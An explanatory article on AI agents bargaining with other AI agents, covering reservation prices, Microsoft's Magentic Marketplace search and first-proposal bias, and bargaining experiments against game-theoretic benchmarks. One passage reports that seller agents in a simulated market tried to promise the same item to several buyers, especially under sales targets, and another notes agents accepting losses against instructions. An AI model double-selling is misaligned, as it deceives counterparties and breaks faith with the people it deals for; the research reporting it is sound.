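# AI agents negotiating and transacting with other AI agents

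## Deals in which both parties are AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in plain language and carries out the steps to reach it, such as searching, writing messages, filling in forms and paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In an agent-to-agent deal, a buyer and a seller each leave a negotiation or purchase to an agent, and the two agents settle it between them. The principals may be two people buying and selling a bicycle, a traveller and a hotel, or a supermarket chain and one of its suppliers. Researchers want to know whether the agents get their principals a fair deal, and how much a person should let an agent commit to without asking.

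Much of what the trade press calls "agentic commerce" falls outside this definition. An agent that opens a web shop, puts a television in the basket and types in a card number has nobody to bargain with. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, describes such agents as simulating a person who points and clicks, and calls the appearance of two agents working together an illusion, because the shop has no agent of its own. The buyer's agent can make only the requests the web form allows. In catering, the paper's example, almost everything is negotiable, but the website often has only a contact form, and a member of staff follows up.

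Deals between two agents also differ from deals between an agent and a person. A company's purchasing software may write to a supplier's sales manager, who can lose patience, call a colleague, or notice that an offer looks too good to be true. Two agents can converse as freely as people do, but the people or companies they act for need not read any of the conversation before the goods arrive.

### From instruction to delivery

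In economics, a seller's reservation price is the least the seller will accept, and a buyer's is the most the buyer will pay. Each depends on the party's outside option, which is what that party gets if no deal is made. If a junk dealer has offered $40 for a used desk, the seller has no reason to take less from anyone else, so the seller's reservation price is $40. If a nearby shop sells an equally good desk for $70, the buyer has no reason to pay more, so the buyer's reservation price is $70.

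A deal begins when the buyer and seller instruct their agents. The buyer might ask for a desk that fits a 120-centimetre alcove, for at most $70, this week, while the seller provides a description, a few photographs and a minimum price of $40. The buyer's agent searches the listings and asks the seller's agent how wide the desk is and whether the drawers slide properly. The seller's agent answers and offers the desk for $65. The buyer's agent counters with $45, and after another exchange or two one of the agents accepts $50. The buyer's agent pays from a card or wallet that the buyer has linked to it, and the desk is delivered. Delivery may be the first stage at which a person looks at the desk, so a mistake in the buyer's instruction, such as not mentioning the radiator under the window, can go unnoticed until then.

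The surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices, here $30. At a price *p* the buyer gains 70 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40, so the gains always add up to $30. A price of $50, for example, gives the buyer $20 and the seller $10. As long as price is the only open term, haggling can change how the surplus is split but can't increase it, and the surplus is lost if the agents fail to agree. If the seller had wanted at least $80, there would have been no surplus, and both agents should have walked away.

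The two sides have to haggle because neither knows the other's limit. A neutral program that knew both limits could set a price at once. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the IT services company Cognizant describes a demonstration it built on this idea. Language models do the searching and talking, and ordinary code, which the company calls an arbiter, sets the price. The arbiter takes the seller's floor *S* and an upper limit *U*, which is the buyer's ceiling or the list price, whichever is lower, and picks the price that maximizes (*U* − price) × (price − *S*). The two factors have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal, which puts the price halfway, at (*U* + *S*)/2. This is the simplest case of the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution.

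For a desk with a list price of $60, *U* is 60, *S* is 40 and the price is $50, as in the example. But the rule relies on accurate figures. A seller who enters a floor of $50 instead of the true $40 gets $55 for the same desk.

### Why economists expect gains

The economic argument starts from transaction costs, the expense of using a market. Ronald Coase made them central to economics in 1937 by using them to explain why firms exist. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list the main ones as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and note that software might do these tasks at very low cost.

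Suppose the buyer and seller of the desk would each spend half an hour on messages, and each values an hour at $30. Haggling would then cost them $30 in total, which is the entire surplus, so a sensible pair would not bother. If agents write the messages, the sale goes ahead. Shahidi and colleagues expect deals that nobody would otherwise have attempted to matter perhaps more than the time saved on deals that people already make.

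Rothschild and colleagues focus on how agents make communication easier. A person who is unhappy with a tax preparer may stay because switching means explaining their finances to someone new. An assistant agent that already has this information can give it to ten preparers in an afternoon, and they then have to compete for the client. Rothschild and colleagues also expect platforms such as Amazon or OpenTable to lose some of their market power, since part of what these platforms sell is a standard way for buyers and sellers to communicate. The platforms would keep some of that power because they also vouch for sellers and settle disputes, which easier communication does not replace.

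Bargaining may also change. Classic models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. Agents are limited by computing power instead, so Shahidi and colleagues imagine them running many negotiations at once and starting talks on a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

It is unclear who gains from these deals. If agents make it easy for every buyer to send inquiries, someone selling a single desk may receive hundreds of them within hours. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who already struggle with floods of AI-written job applications. They add that many economists once expected the internet to even out prices, which largely did not happen, and that firms may respond to capable buying agents by making their pricing harder to understand.

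*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises two further doubts. The first is that an agent's choices will never exactly match its principal's wishes. In a large market, these errors average out and leave prices unaffected if they are independent and unbiased, but they would not be if agents shared a bias towards certain marketplaces. The second is that both sides may choose stubborn agents. A negotiator benefits from sending a delegate who is less eager to agree than they are, and in theory they can make a software agent as eager or reluctant as they like, which they can't do with a human. If the buyer and the seller both choose stubborn agents, the sale fails and they lose the gains from it.

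Arguments about deals between AI agents are so far theoretical. They give good reason to think that agents can cut the cost of finding and talking to a counterparty, but much weaker reason to think that any particular buyer or seller will get the savings.

### What drops out when no person is present

Some of the effort that agents save people also protected them. When buying a desk takes an evening, people make few such purchases, and they have time to inspect the desk, notice that the price seems odd, ask a friend and sleep on the decision. Effort also helps sellers judge buyers. A seller who gets a careful message can guess that its writer is serious, but not once such messages take no effort to write.

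Agents seem to fail most often at asking their principal questions. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa had 22 personal agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. These agents were buying from shops, and when the other party is also an agent, there is no shop assistant to ask the question for them.

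Deals between AI agents also lack the professional restraint of human negotiators, who have some sense of what not to do to the other side, partly from training and partly from having to meet them again. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relaying the Financial Times, reported in October 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was consulting law firms on how lawyers press a client's case while honouring fair outcomes. According to the same report, Anthropic had not yet decided how often an agent should ask its user for guidance during a negotiation.

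Instead of relying on habits, principals and companies set limits beforehand. An operating envelope is the set of stated conditions and limits within which an agent may act without asking. For the desk, these are the width, the deadline, the $70 ceiling and perhaps a rule against giving out a home address. A stake cap limits the value an agent may commit, per deal or in total. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reported that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Human sign-off is a person's approval of a specific deal before it becomes binding. Cognizant's arbiter requires it before any money moves. Each of these measures can slow deals or cause agents to miss bargains, but the public seems to like checking. In a survey by the identity company Okta, also reported by Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without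 review.

### Where agents were dealing in late 2026

Shopping agents are the best-measured case, and the amounts are small. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, according to a New York Times figure cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, two thousand times as much. This comparison slightly understates agents' share, because Link carries only a portion of Stripe's agent transactions (iProUP, *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday*, 2026).

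Other counts are similar. iProUP cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined but made well under 1% of purchases, according to COIN-TURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

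Vendors tend to report growth rates. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, another fraud-prevention firm, reports that agent orders on the firm's network were 197 times their level in the previous peak season, which is possible only if the earlier number was tiny. Forter uses a strict definition, counting only orders in which the agent handled the purchase from finding the product to paying for it. It also found that only 20% of these orders went through a commerce protocol, a standard interface that lets a shop's systems deal directly with buying software. The rest presumably went through checkout pages meant for people, and even orders placed through a protocol don't necessarily involve bargaining.

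Holiday sales figures are weaker evidence. Adobe found that visitors who reached American shops from AI services on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, while the analytics firm Quantum Metric found that in the five days before, they were less likely to buy than the average visitor (3.01% against 3.82%). etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), which compares the two figures, points out that Adobe counts people who follow a link from an AI service, so its figure doesn't measure how often AI handled the purchase. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that sales grew 69% faster at brands with AI shopper agents than at traditional retailers. The agents may have caused the difference, or brands that were already growing may be more likely to buy such software.

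OpenAI launched a wallet in November that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, and Meta's agent, Muse, passed 10 million active users the same month, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop. Rothschild and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents that imitate human visitors would meet this kind of resistance from businesses that earn part of their revenue from advertising.

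Software bargaining has gone furthest in procurement, where companies buy from their suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding. This trade-press account covers only the buyers' side. A company's statement that it "uses AI negotiators" doesn't show whether its suppliers use them too, so some of these deals may be between an agent and a person.

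Software also makes many very small payments to other software. The data firm Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, according to COIN-TURK. They totaled $3.7 million, or about five cents each, which leaves little to negotiate.

Deals in which agents bargain on both sides are still mostly demonstrations and experiments. In September, Cognizant called systems in which agents negotiate binding prices and complete the transaction "not practical yet". Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes how, two months later, the company showed a personal agent bargaining through the arbiter with the agent of a hotel, the Seabreeze Inn, in a demonstration environment called Cailville. Real goods changed hands in Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth a little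 over $4,000, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). Researchers have used simulations to study such deals at a larger scale. They have examined the search stage most closely in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an artificial market with agents as both customers and businesses.

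## How buying agents find offers and why the first offer tends to win

A buyer's agent has to find sellers before it can negotiate. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this stage in Microsoft's simulated market, where no one intervenes once a run begins. The buying agents came close to the best available deal when the search was good, but they usually took the first offer they received.

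A central server runs the market. All agents can send text messages and fetch new messages, but only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can send order proposals, which list items, quantities and prices. A customer's agent buys by paying for a particular proposal. Because businesses cannot search for customers, a restaurant sells only to customers whose agents write to it first.

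The customers and businesses are fictional. Some runs use Mexican restaurants and others use contractors. One customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas for about $10.99 from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two such features. The researchers generated several businesses for each customer that sell the right items at varying prices, but gave only some of them the features the customer wants. A search returns names and descriptions, so an agent usually has to ask whether a restaurant has live music.

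The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller models with public weights (GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b). They ran each experiment five times. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

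To score a purchase, Bansal and colleagues use the formula

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer, in dollars, to have the whole request met, and *P* is the price. The fit, *F*, is 1 if the purchase includes every item and feature, and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items, so a customer whose items cost $10 on average has a value of $20. A suitable offer at $12 then yields 20 − 12 = 8, and a suitable offer at $9 yields 11. An unsuitable offer at $12 yields 0 − 12 = −12, because the customer has paid for something useless. Buying nothing yields 0.

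The heavy penalty for a bad fit makes it worth asking questions. An agent that pays $12 without checking for live music breaks even only if the restaurant has a 60% chance of being suitable. The formula has no term for time or messages, so an agent with one suitable offer loses nothing by looking for a second.

### Good search and ordinary search

The study's main measure is consumer welfare, the sum of *U* over all purchases. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules that use information an agent would normally have to find. The first rule picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, and the second picks the cheapest of those businesses, ignoring features such as live music. The third picks at random among businesses with both the right items and the right features. The fourth picks the cheapest of these, which gives the best possible result.

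In the realistic condition, called lexical search, an agent writes its own query and gets back pages of ten businesses matched on their menus. All the commercial models did better than picking at random, or picking the cheapest, among businesses that sold the requested items. Talking to sellers therefore helped, because agents learned about features that both rules ignore. The models did not do better than picking at random among businesses that met every requirement.

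In the other condition, perfect search, each agent starts with the three businesses that best match its request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum in this condition. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that GPT-5 and both Claude models were also near it. The models and sellers were the same in both conditions, so most of the shortfall under ordinary search comes from trouble finding the right sellers, and much less comes from talking to them.

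Smaller models varied more. GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search, but the open models as a group did notably worse when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14b could barely take part. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought from several businesses with no apparent reason for choosing them.

### Longer lists and worse purchases

A buying agent's consideration set is the group of sellers its search returns. A person may look at five restaurants, and one hope is that agents will look at a hundred. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the larger restaurant market by raising the number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result is a poor guide to its performance at its usual settings.

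Microsoft gives approximate totals, against an optimum of about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100–1,400 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

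GPT-5 has a range because Microsoft's account gives two final figures, 1,400 in the text and about 1,100 in the chart. The chart matches the 44% fall reported in the paper. With either figure, GPT-5 was the best buyer when it had three results, and GPT-4.1 was the best with a hundred.

The last column counts messages, each sent to one seller, so it gives an upper limit on how many sellers an agent contacted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote to at most ten of the hundred restaurants and Sonnet 4 to at most about fifteen, no matter how long the list was. GPT-5 contacted up to about 40. Only Gemini wrote to every business in its results.

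Gemini lost about a fifth of its welfare even though it wrote to every seller, and Sonnet 4 lost welfare while writing to only a few. The models that lost less seem to have been better at guessing from a list which restaurants to contact, whereas Sonnet 4 often wrote to restaurants that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that replies from badly matched sellers fill up the text the model has to keep track of and make a poor proposal more likely to be among the first to arrive. The order of arrival matters only if agents tend to accept early proposals.

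### The advantage of replying first

First-proposal bias is the tendency of a buying agent to accept the first complete offer it receives without comparing others. Bansal and colleagues measured it by recording how often each model paid for the first, second or third proposal it received. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b always took the first. Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. The most balanced result was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

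The paper summarises these results as a 10 to 30 times advantage for response speed over quality. That range compares how often agents chose the first proposal with how often they chose the third, but for GPT-4.1 with contractors the ratio is only 4.5. The range is also less precise than it looks. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each market. Sonnet 4.5 would then have chosen the first proposal 14 times and the third once, a ratio of 14. If one of those 14 purchases had gone to the third proposal, the ratio would have been 6.5.

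Chance is still a poor explanation for the bias toward the first proposal. An agent picking at random among three proposals would have about a 0.03% chance of taking the first at least 12 times out of 15, as GPT-OSS-20b did.

The "over quality" part of the claim is harder to support because the paper does not spell out whether the competing proposals differed in price or fit. If they were equally good, taking the first one did the customer no harm, and the test shows only that agents choose the faster of two equal offers. The first offer might win less often when it is worse than a later one, but measuring the difference would require proposals of known, unequal quality.

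How much the bias costs a customer also depends on how sellers respond to it. If reply speed is unrelated to price, taking the first suitable offer is as good as picking a suitable offer at random. But if a customer values a meal at $20 and their agent accepts any suitable offer below that, the restaurant with the fastest agent has no reason to charge $9 when it could charge $19. The welfare figures don't include this effect because sellers in Magentic Marketplace do not learn from earlier sales. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point to the same limit in *BazaarBench*. Their simulated market keeps a record of sales and promises over 30 days, whereas Magentic Marketplace covers a single transaction and carries nothing over to the next.

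### Order of arrival and order in a list

A buying agent can also show list-position bias, favouring an option because of its place in a list. Bansal and colleagues tested for this by varying the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b chose the last business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

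The same Qwen model always took the first restaurant proposal to arrive, so a general preference for whatever comes first cannot explain both results. A model reading a list can see every option, while a model with one proposal has to decide whether to wait for others. Sellers can also benefit from a preference for early proposals by buying better servers to reply faster, whereas the platform usually decides the order of a list. Bansal and colleagues call the preference for early proposals anchoring, but the term usually means that an opening figure pulls the rest of a negotiation towards it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that kind of effect, with the first quote in a market also influencing the opening quotes on the other side.

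In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the hotels in a different order. Five small models with public weights picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to differences between the hotels, though some favored one position; several Qwen3 models chose the first hotel only about 20% of the time. Kireyev treats responding to the hotels rather than their order as a test that a model must pass before researchers can infer its preferences from its choices.

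Among models that pass, being listed first works more like a small discount. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models pairs of matching products, such as headphones, and raised the price of one until the model stopped choosing it. When two products were identical and cost the same, every model nearly always chose the first. For the models that responded to price, a premium of at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones, was enough to cancel this preference. For GPT-4o mini, it took 14%, and two weaker models kept choosing the first product even when it cost 80% more.

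These results seem to conflict with the even choices that Bansal and colleagues found in strong models, perhaps because the tasks differed. Models in the headphone study had to name one product immediately, whereas agents in Magentic Marketplace used the list to decide whom to contact and bought later. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites another benchmark, ACES, in which Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini shopping agents chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. List position therefore seems to affect strong models' choices, but mostly when the options are hard to tell apart or the page is long.

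### Models, instructions and market design

Bansal and colleagues suspect a deep limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time, because every working model showed first-proposal bias. This is only weak evidence, since the models also shared a market, a set of instructions and a basic agent program, any of which could have caused the bias.

The instructions seem the least likely cause. Each agent had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, which requires comparing prices. The instructions also included the average total price of the items, so the agent could roughly judge whether an offer was cheap, but a below-average price is no reason to stop when the agent loses nothing by waiting.

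The market's design is a more likely explanation for why the first offer tends to win. None of the five actions lets a buying agent find out how many sellers are still preparing a proposal, so an agent with one suitable offer and no new messages can't tell whether a better one is coming. Microsoft accepts that the marketplace's design shaped the results, along with the agents' abilities.

Stopping early can also be the right decision. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) derives the best search rule for a buyer when each inspection has a cost. The buyer ranks the firms by a score, inspects them in that order, drops any firm that fails a check, and buys from the first that passes them all. Stopping there is safe because the ranking already reflects what the buyer expects from each firm. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, inspection costs the customer nothing,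 and the agent first sees the proposal from the fastest seller.

Nobody seems to have repeated the arrival-order test on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from web shops, where there is no selling agent. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine simulated shopping sites, using requests with exactly one best answer. In the largest shop, with 2,112 products per task on 88 pages of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of runs when the site was neutral. When the site used common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and rankings that favour certain products, the model stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought something that met the stated requirements but was not the best option.

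In a smaller shop, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Since agents had usually seen the product before the move, its new position seems to have affected how they judged it as well as whether they saw it.

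Li and colleagues then kept the same model but changed its procedure, using a program that makes an agent establish the customer's objective before it browses and check its decision before it buys. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of optimal purchases in the largest shop rose from 0% to 80%. In the smaller general shop, the model's success rate also rose with reasoning effort, from 51.7% at low effort to 90% at high effort. But Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the same program.

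On this evidence, language models probably accept the first acceptable option by default, though strong ones can do better when their program makes them check other options. Magentic Marketplace gave them little reason to check. An experiment could test this by giving agents the same proposals one at a time in some runs and all together in others. If the bias toward the first offer disappeared when the proposals came together, the problem would be that agents don't wait for more offers. If it remained, they would also be bad at comparing offers.

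### Collecting offers before choosing

Market operators could counter the bias by requiring agents to collect a minimum number of quotes, or to collect offers for a fixed period, before paying. There seems to be no published test of either rule in a market of agents, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and related experiments.

Suppose suitable offers are equally likely to cost any amount from $7 to $13. The expected lowest price among *n* offers is 7 + 6/(*n* + 1). An agent that takes the first offer pays $10 on average, one that waits for three and takes the cheapest pays $8.50, and one that waits for ten pays about $7.55. Most of the savings come from the first few quotes, so a rule requiring three would capture much of them.

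The quotes have to be suitable, though. An agent could satisfy a three-quote rule with one good offer and two from restaurants without live music, and a seller running several agents could supply all three quotes. A high minimum could also do harm if it led agents to contact poorly matched sellers, as Gemini's results with long lists suggest. It would make more sense to filter sellers for fit first, then require a few quotes from the rest.

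Most of the reward for speed would disappear if the buyer's agent collected proposals for a fixed time, say ten minutes, before seeing any of them. The agent would then choose from a list, which strong models do fairly well, and the market could shuffle the list so that no seller regularly came first. Shuffling would not help a customer whose agent always takes the first item, but it would stop sellers or platforms from exploiting that habit.

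A collection window works only if sellers keep their offers open until it closes, and they may not. In Wang and colleagues' simulated second-hand market, accepting an offer does not reserve the item. Under ordinary instructions, all five models they tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and they tried more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. A market with a collection window would probably need to reserve items for buyers or penalise sellers who withdraw.

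It also matters whether sellers can see each other's quotes. In the market studied in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, agents improved on a standing quote by the smallest amount they could. With visible quotes and a fixed closing time, the last seller to act could win by undercutting the best offer by a cent, which would again reward timing. If quotes stayed hidden until the window closed, each seller would have to offer a competitive price from the start.

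Some buyers need neither rule. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) models a buyer who wants one unit at or below a maximum price, regards every price under it as equally good, and therefore loses nothing by accepting the first qualifying offer. The paper concludes that approaching several sellers at once helps only if all the negotiations must start before any of them finishes. If the buyer can immediately try again at almost no cost, approaching sellers one at a time is at least as good. A collection window would force negotiations to start together, so an agent facing one should write to several sellers at the beginning.

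Buyers can do some of this on their own. An agent's program can withhold payment until a few suitable quotes arrive, and a principal can make that a condition of the agent's authority to pay. But the platform would still decide which sellers appear in the search results. If it filled the first page with sponsored sellers, an agent could carefully compare three quotes and still miss the best restaurant.

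## How two agents bargain over a price

Once a buyer's agent has picked a seller, the two agents have to agree on a price. In the desk sale, where the limits are $40 and $70, the seller's agent opens at $65 and the buyer's agent counters with $45. The seller's agent then makes a concession by lowering its price to $50, and the buyer's agent accepts. If both had kept refusing, the talks would have ended without a deal, leaving each principal with their outside option.

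The opening figure, or anchor, affects the final price. If two agents bargaining over a desk meet in the middle, openings of $65 and $45 lead to a price of $55, while openings of $85 and $45 lead to $65. But an extreme anchor may lead the other agent to conclude that no deal is possible and leave.

### What delay costs

Economists describe the loss from slow talks with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a deal for each round that passes without agreement. A round is one offer and the reply to it. With a factor of 0.9, the desk's $30 surplus is worth $30 if the agents agree in the first round, $27 in the second and 30 × 0.9² = $24.30 in the third, when they settled. The buyer's $20 gain is then worth $16.20 and the seller's $10 gain $8.10.

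Patience also affects who gets the larger share. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers and know each other's limits and discount factors. Suppose both factors are 0.9, and let *x* be the share of the surplus that the party making an offer can keep. If the other party refuses, it can make the next offer and keep *x* one round later, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The first offer therefore has to leave it 0.9*x*, so 1 − *x* = 0.9*x*, and *x* is 1/1.9, or about 53%. The seller's agent should open at $55.79, and the buyer's agent should accept at once.

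If the factors differ, the party that opens keeps

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* × *e*)

where *d* is the other side's factor and *e* is its own. A seller with a factor of 0.9 who opens against a buyer with a factor of 0.4 keeps 0.6/0.64, about 94% of the surplus, and sells the desk for about $68. The buyer pays heavily for being impatient even though neither side ever waits.

### Nine models against a theoretical benchmark

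Agents rarely know as much about each other as Rubinstein's parties do. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in which one side had private information. A supplier makes goods for $30 a unit, a retailer sells them for $60, and they must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the supplier considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers with messages attached for up to ten rounds, and earn nothing if they fail to agree. Their prompts contain the profit formulas and both sides' discount factors, but no advice on strategy.

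With these prices, the pair does best by trading 80 units when demand is high, for a surplus of about $2,160, and 40 units when it is low, for about $960. The payment only divides the surplus between the agents, but they can lose surplus by choosing the wrong quantity, failing to agree or taking too long.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a benchmark from game theory, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party makes the best offer or reply given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after seeing what the other does. If the supplier opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand retailer would accept. If the retailer refuses, the supplier infers that demand is low and accepts the retailer's counter-offer in the second round. If the retailer opens, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand, and the supplier accepts immediately. Averaged over the cases, the ideal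 negotiation takes 1.25 rounds.

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and ranged from the older GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The main results come from a core set of 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu then repeated the set without messages, so the agents could exchange only numbers.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of undiscounted surplus |
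|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% |
| Agents with messages | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% |
| Agents with numbers only | 96.4% | 3.15 | 92.8% |

Before any discount for delay, the agents captured nearly all the available surplus. Almost two-thirds of the shortfall came from agreements on the wrong quantity. The payment doesn't change the total surplus, and the sale of a desk involves no negotiation over quantity, so any agreement to sell one captures the full undiscounted surplus. Another eighth of the shortfall came from deals in which one side accepted a loss, against its instructions. These made up 6.5% of all deals, and nearly all of them involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B.

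After discounting, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. The loss ranged from about 25% when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9 to about 39% when the buyer's was 0.4. The paper's abstract gives a lower range, 21% to 34%.

Liang and Xu call this figure a stress test, because a round between two language models lasts seconds and no real buyer loses a tenth of a deal's value in that time. The figure becomes realistic when each round includes a slow step. For example, if a manager has to approve every counter-offer and looks at them once a day, three rounds take three days.

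They trace much of the delay to the suppliers' opening offers. Suppliers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between high and low demand, which suits neither kind of retailer. In the benchmark, suppliers make an offer that separates the two kinds. But this can't be the whole explanation, since negotiations took about as long when the retailer opened (2.97 rounds, against 2.99 when the supplier did). Retailers who opened asked for nearly the right quantities, 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the agents presumably spent the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

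### Messages and stated patience

Removing the messages slightly reduced agreement and surplus, so conversation seems to help agents reach a deal, but they can haggle almost as well with numbers alone. Removing them also changed how the surplus was split, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini buyers' share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the split moved in the seller's favour for the two stronger Gemini models. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A company therefore can't assume that restricting its agent to numeric offers will help its side.

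The discount factor in the prompt had a larger effect. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed. Under the benchmark they would get 91% and 13%, so the results moved in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but their design explains only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total.

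Some of the remaining variation depends on which company made the models, a factor that calculation leaves out. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Liang and Xu can't say what in the models' training causes the differences. Buyers and sellers also got different prompts, so these figures describe the models under one set of instructions.

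Liang and Xu tested whether a principal gains by misstating its patience in its agent's prompt. They varied the stated discount factor separately from the true one, with a higher factor meaning more patience. For a seller whose true factor was 0.9, stating 0.9 worked best on average with every model. Five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt understated the principal's patience. GPT-4o-mini earned about $278 more per deal with a stated factor of 0.7, on deals with an average surplus of about $1,560. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers with a stated factor of 0.9.

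These gains are probably too high. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings in each case and measured the gain on the same negotiations, so the gain could never be negative, and some of it is luck. A separate test did show that the setting affects earnings. A more serious limit is that each agent's prompt included the other side's factor as well as its own. In a real negotiation, the seller's agent would have to guess the buyer's patience from its behaviour, and nobody has tested whether the gains would remain.

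When the prompt left out the discount factor, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the agents captured about the same undiscounted surplus. Stating a discount factor makes agents finish somewhat sooner, though still far later than the benchmark.

### Anchors and ignored bargaining power

Comparing agents with an ideal strategy doesn't show whether people would do better. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on the same task, the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. An even split would be $230,000. The researchers took the human negotiations from an earlier study and ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model as buyer and seller.

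They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. *a* sets how quickly the offer changes, *b* is half the total change, *c* sets when the offer changes fastest, and *d* is the price in the middle of the curve.

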